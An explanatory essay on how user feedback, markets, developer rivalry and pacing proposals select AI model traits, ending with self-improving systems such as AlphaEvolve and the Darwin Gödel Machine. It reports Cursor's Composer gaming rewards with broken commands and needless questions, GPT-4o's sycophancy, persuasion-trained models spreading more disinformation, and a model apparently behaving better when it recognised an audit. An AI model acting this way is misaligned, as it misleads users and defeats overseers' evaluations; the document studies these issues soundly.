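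Users give developers feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick one of two answers, keep or delete code a model wrote, and come back the next day or cancel. Developers convert some of these records into rewards for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the resulting model. OpenAI then runs automatic tests on each candidate model, and staff try it by hand. Finally, OpenAI gives the candidate to a small group of users in an *A/B test* and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

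OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, while Cursor, which sells a code editor, can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and retrains the model. According to a summary on daily.dev, users of Composer 1.5 then kept its edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to game the rewards by issuing broken commands, which escaped the penalty for a bad result, and by asking needless questions instead of making edits that a user might reject.

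The developer also decides what each model costs and who gets it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 a task for Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. The two models scored 63.2 and 64.8 per cent respectively on Cursor's own benchmark, so many programmers would have reason to choose the cheaper one. Routing can also override a user's choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that from September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model other than the one the user had selected. Routing also affects the next round of feedback, because users can rate only the model that answers them.

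### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Developers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also concluded that the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

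A modest change in weights can be enough to reverse which answer wins. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the reward, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. At 30 per cent it loses by 0.71 to 0.73. (The numbers are invented.)

Before OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT, its automatic tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that users in A/B tests preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees quoted in the Khaleej Times copy of the article. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said that it felt off,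 but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

According to an investigation excerpted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, the A/B testers had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. OpenAI had changed the system prompt by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time but find it irritating by the twentieth. The people who complained in public may also have had different tastes from those in the test.

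OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is also hard to measure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, but it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return rates had helped favour HH. According to an account quoted by Platformer, users in one study rated chatbots' answers more highly when they endorsed the user's behaviour, trusted those chatbots more and were more likely to want their advice again. OpenAI's research with the MIT Media Lab also found that longer daily use correlated with worse outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but the correlation still makes frequent use a poor measure of benefit.

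### Resistance to GPT-4o's retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from most users' menus. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it, for example in creative work. Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

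OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that it would be removed from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI had already replaced it as the default and limited it to subscribers. A developer that retires models with few users also has much control over how many users each model has.

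The second wave of protest was larger. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and activity peaked around the retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. Only 11 per cent mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. Wu gathered the posts by protest hashtag, so the figures cannot be generalised to most users.

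OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, but it had already changed GPT-4o's successors. It credits feedback from GPT-4o's users with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of tones and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. One of GPT-4o's traits therefore passed to later models through a product decision. OpenAI also selected against part of what the protesters liked by adding safeguards that discourage close relationships with the chatbot.

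Some users tried to preserve the model by distilling it themselves, training copies on its output. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI release the weights of retired models as an archive. Other companies' software can still use some versions of GPT-4o, but *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access. Similar complaints followed in November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Fans of that model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). Part of the resistance may therefore come from familiarity with whichever model people have been using.

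### Training a model to win an audience

The April update changed too much at once to isolate the effect of user approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights, to please simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, using 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for each task. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on two competing texts and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the text that the majority chose and the reasoning that had produced it. The other method also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

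El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles. With the second method, Qwen's texts beat those of the original model in 50.5 per cent of sales contests, 53.0 per cent of elections and 57.5 per cent of social media contests. Llama's won 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 per cent respectively. They used GPT-4o to check the texts for harmful content.

| Share of texts containing | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
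|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The best-known result is a 189 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

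Some of the harm must come from something other than chasing approval. Qwen's false product claims rose by two fifths while its sales hardly improved, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself made its pitches less accurate. The study compares the fine-tuned model with the original, so it cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of chasing approval. A control model fine-tuned to imitate randomly chosen texts would have helped.

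The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The buyers, simulated or human, saw only the pitch. None of them received a watch case made of the wrong material, returned it or wrote a bad review, so the experiment measures which pitches buyers choose when they never find out about a lie.

### A simulated market

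The market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, in which agents with different system prompts do arithmetic, includes a control condition of this kind. All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each of the 25 rounds they all received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for every token they wrote. A descendant of one of the five most profitable survivors replaced each bankrupt agent. The agents never learned the rules or their own results, so they could not plan for either.

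Both markets put similar pressure on the first generation. An agent would lose an average of 215 units a round in the market with fines if it had the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, and 209 in the market with charges if it wrote the initial average of 309 tokens. To break even, an agent had to answer correctly 80 per cent of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

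| Average of ten runs | Fine for errors | Charge for tokens | No money, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with surviving descendants | 5.1 of 20 | 1.3 of 20 | 6.7 of 20 |
| Share of final agents from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The fall to 10 per cent is a case of *correlated traits*, which change together because they share a cause. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off Claude's separate reasoning mode, so the model had to work out a long multiplication in its visible answer. Prompts that evolved under the token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". They saved tokens by suppressing the working, which also reduced accuracy. In terms of Price's equation, accuracy covaried negatively with fitness. Agents that wrote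 more were also more accurate in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the link.

Some of the rise to 94 per cent in the market with fines might have happened without selection. In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, possibly because Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. That rise was about half as large, though with only ten runs it was not statistically significant. The difference between 94 and 67 per cent at the end was significant, so selection explains at least part of the improvement.

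The ancestry of the agents supports the same conclusion. Agents died at about the same rate under the token charge as in the neutral condition, but every survivor descended from one founder in eight of ten runs under the charge and in none of the neutral runs.

Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model, on a simple task chosen to make selection easy to see. The agents did not bargain or communicate, and customers could not leave after a wrong answer. Few buyers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the token market is a better guide to work that buyers seldom check, such as summaries of documents they have no time to read. Most real markets reward both quality and low cost, a combination the experiment did not include.

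### Family trees of open models

Among open models, the people who adapt a model help decide which of its traits survive. Laufer and colleagues tracked traits along the links between parent models and their adaptations on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15 per cent of the 320,065 links. The researchers could put the twenty most common licences in an order that 84 per cent of the changes followed. Restrictive licences, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models, were mostly near the start of this order, and several that allow almost any use came later. Some of these changes may breach the terms of the parent's licence. The researchers infer that the market and developers' habits favour openness more strongly than the threat of legal action deters it.

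Like language support, documentation drifts from parent model to child. It shrinks by about half, and in about 30 per cent of derived models it contains phrases such as "automatically generated". The model's stated task changes in 23 per cent of parent-child links, and 95 per cent of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks.

These trends mostly belong to the transmission term of Price's equation, because Laufer and colleagues compared parents with their children. To measure selection, they would also have had to check whether models with permissive licences or fewer languages leave more descendants. The result depends on whether success means downloads or children. The most downloaded model in their data detected explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

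In an asexual organism, most mutations are random copying errors, so they seldom change all the offspring in the same direction. People fine-tune models deliberately and often for similar reasons, which explains why models fine-tuned from the same parent can be more like each other than like the parent. A developer can also merge two models into one that has two parents, though this is still uncommon. The family trees also leave out unrecorded relationships, including most distillation.

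### Where reliability pays

Buyers reward reliability when they can see that it is missing. AI Engineer recounts that programmers liked the speed of an early Cursor model but did not find it capable enough for daily work. Cursor then set out to build a model that its own developers would choose every day. An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because bad code tends to cause trouble for the person who kept it.

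Business customers seem to value consistency too. OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT quickly, but it lets organisations keep some older ones for a limited time while they adapt (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* linked OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. This fits the idea that buyers pay for dependable work, but Anthropic could have gained for other reasons, such as price or salesmanship.

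Pressure from rivals can have the same effect. In December 2025 Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans for this. Of those goals, personalisation is the most likely to bring back the problem of April 2025, because a chatbot that adapts to each user can also learn what each user likes to hear.

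There is much less evidence that buyers reward good conduct towards other people. The April episode shows that users can reject behaviour they find embarrassing or annoying, at least when it is obvious. But a campaign that buys persuasive advertisements is not the one harmed when they mislead voters, and it may benefit. El and Zou point out that companies usually answer for harm to the public only when a court finds them liable. In such cases customer satisfaction does not select against the harm, so any pressure to avoid it has to come from the law, the developer or the people affected.

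## Competition between developers, and attempts to slow it

A developer that spends an extra month preventing such harm can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This competition selects among whole companies, favouring those that quickly turn money into better models.

### How rivalry turns money into pace

A developer's revenue, and the hope of much more, attracts investors. The developer uses their money to buy chips and train a better model, which brings in more revenue. OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity have grown at almost the same rate. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, while computing capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to about 1.9 gigawatts. The industry's capital spending, at nearly $1 trillion a year, is far larger than such revenues,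 so much of it is a bet on future sales.

A lead loses its value quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions was falling 40-fold a year, and that on other tests the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. At 40-fold a year, customers can buy the same performance six months later for about a sixth of the price. A developer that stops improving its model therefore has to cut its price or lose customers. It may also have to pay more for staff. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta tried to catch up by hiring, and Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

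Some rich companies have held back. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable letting others lead. Both companies have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain if either wins.

If revenue fell short of expectations, growth in computing would slow first. If investors held spending at its present level, training compute would grow only as fast as computing got cheaper. A tenfold increase would then take 5.7 years instead of 1.7, at the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give. Developers that depend on outside capital would suffer more than Google, which can pay for chips with advertising revenue. Installed chips would keep running, probably at lower rents, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, though with fewer experiments.

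### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study how a race to build AI affects the level of safety that teams choose. In their model, *n* teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

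Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calls the result a race to the bottom, because each firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to do the same.

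If teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(ne). If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). In both cases, s cannot exceed 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
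| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

More rivals usually lower safety, because the gap between the best two teams shrinks. But when teams know only their own capability and enmity is below 1/7, a third team slightly reduces the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions. Information raises the risk because a team that knows nothing gains only a small increase in its chance of winning by cutting safety, while a runner-up that can see a narrow gap knows that a small cut will close it. Lower enmity reduces the risk. If firms agreed in advance to share very large profits and this halved enmity, the risk with five fully informed teams would fall from 67 to 45 per cent.

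The model assumes a single race with one winner and one choice of safety, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can respond to one another. This difference matters most for the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. A firm that can see its rival holding back has a reason to hold back too, while a firm that can't see has to worry that its rival is racing in secret. Publishing capabilities could therefore make a single final race more dangerous but a long slowdown easier to sustain.

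*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory version of the race also took their opponent's previous choice into account, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The experiment was only a game, and executives have more to lose than its participants did, but the finding is a reason to watch the companies in second and third place at least as closely as the leader.

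### When caution pays

The race model gives a team no private reason to be safe, because a disaster hits everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but alone bear the risk of an accident. If two careful firms compete for a prize, each wins half the time. A firm that cuts corners against a careful rival might always finish first, but if it loses everything with probability p, it gains only when p is below one half (ignoring the cost of safety). Liability law has a similar effect because it makes developers pay for some of the harm they cause to outsiders. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

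Reputation may encourage good practices without a court's involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread through hiring. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

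Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and the essay offers no figures. One case to check it against is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, and OpenAI had made the same commitment by December, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But the White House had meanwhile recommended similar steps to the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, so imitation may not be the main reason for OpenAI's commitment.

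### Deliberate delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. This suggests that investors were not alarmed, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost the company.

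The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues. Chips meant for pretraining can run experiments instead, and the delayed run in January can use the results. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 30 per cent more of it. Anthropic may therefore lose a good part of its lead over competitors while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

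The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it for every model as AI takes over more of the research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even six more generations of models, each with its own wait, would add at most twelve weeks.

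凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a series of safety incidents. It says the company described the competitive disadvantage as real. Siegler, writing about an earlier pause in August, says cynics suspected that the laboratories wanted to keep newcomers out, cut spending before selling shares, or hide a shortage of chips. A pause chosen for any of these reasons would probably end when it stopped being useful to the company.

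### Compute caps, government review and antitrust

A limit on research would constrain developers more than a delay to one training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its computing for research on capabilities and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under the proposal, it would move most of the computing used for capabilities research to serving customers, safety research and safeguards.

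One rough estimate is that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research compute 4.3-fold, and OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so the cut would undo about 1.3 years of growth. The cap would also cost a company less than leaving chips idle, since chips that serve customers earn money. But the company could move those chips back to research at any time, and progress would then jump.

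Governments could instead review models before release. The White House was planning such reviews in August 2026, according to Siegler. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use. Internal controls matter because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects its decisions to be contested, since nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risks.

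Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, which is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A joint slowdown, like a cartel, appeals to its members because none of them loses customers to a faster rival. A public rule that applies to every company avoids the antitrust problem. So does a limit that each company adopts independently, but any company can later abandon its own limit. Rules in one country also leave foreign competitors free to continue. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would probably require an international agreement, because the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China that export controls on chips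 are meant to preserve.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies measure their progress by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own losses and conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the same error.) Pretraining loss reflects a broad range of abilities in a single number and does not hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do. It can also give early warning of new abilities, before anyone has written a test for them and before potentially risky reinforcement learning.

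The published figures give the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which the recent trend would reach in another two and a half to four months. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

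On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's figures. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. These numbers cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic splits words into more tokens (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). If two models have the same total error of 60 on a passage, and one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. An outside body could fix this by measuring the error per character on a shared set of texts.

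In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as a limit, most importantly that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 lists the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
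| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's graph that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

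Another drawback is that a developer can make the loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to judge a change of training objective that had a legitimate purpose. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the market does not discourage such changes.

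The last drawback is that laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can strengthen bad behaviour. In an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. The audit covered only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

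There is also a risk in the other direction. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining would also improve the models used as monitors. Neither company has published evidence that establishes which risk is greater.

Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism and still support the cap, because it would gain some time and establish a standard that developers could extend. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, progress could quickly return close to its old path.

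### Why effort moves around a cap

Effort moves because a developer has several ways to improve a model, and each gives smaller returns the more it is used. Suppose a model's ability is √x + √y, where x is spending on pretraining, y is spending on reinforcement learning, and the budget is 100. The best split is 50 each, for an ability of 14.1. If a rule limits x to 20, the developer moves the other 30 to reinforcement learning and reaches 13.4. Pretraining spending has fallen by 60 per cent and ability by only 5 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and the loss would be much larger if reinforcement learning worked only on a strong pretrained model.)

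The cap also changes which companies succeed. When every developer sits just below the limit, their models hardly differ in loss, and a trait that does not vary cannot contribute to selection in Price's equation. Customers then choose between models based on their reinforcement learning, tools and price, and investors give more money to the companies that do best on these. Kaplan expects some developers to get around the limit by adding ordinary text prediction to the reinforcement-learning stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

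Something similar has already happened to limits based on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. The laws may not have caused this, since developers already had reason to improve their algorithms, but a developer that wants to avoid the laws' requirements now has another reason to save compute. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25.

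Kaplan proposes tracking pretraining loss together with ability after all training, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer could lower its models' measured ability only by selling a worse product or by cheating on the tests, which embedded evaluators might catch. A cap on research compute is harder to avoid than a cap on loss, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and most experiments need chips. A compute cap would still favour ideas that take few chips to find, and companies whose researchers are good at finding them.

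## AI systems that search for their own improvements

AI systems can also search for improvements themselves. Since 2025, several systems have run a loop in which a language model proposes a change to a program, a test scores the result, and the next round starts from the versions that scored well. If the program is the AI system's own code, the loop can become *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The criterion for this in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

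### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models rewrite parts of the code. The evaluator scores the new programs, and only the best correct ones enter the database, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. The selection rules also preserve some variety, for instance by evolving several groups of programs separately.

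Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers with the schoolbook method and 49 with Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, for matrices of complex numbers. It did this by evolving a program that searches for such methods. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the evaluator ran each search program on several problems from several random starting points, and rewarded both the quality of its best method and how reliably the program found it.

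Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that on more than 50 open mathematical problems the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. A scheduling rule that it wrote recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important calculation in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it sped up the training of its own successor, but only slightly. When algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers save another 1 per cent of training compute about every three days.

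A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. Neither announcement gives the cost of a run or the number of engineering projects that failed.

People still have to decide what counts as better, and this can be most of the work. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but the experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

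### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They began with one coding agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Python code that gave the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

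In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to add that improvement, which produces a child. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

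An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours neglected ones. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050, almost the same as one that scores 20 per cent and has none (0.047).

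Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
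| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

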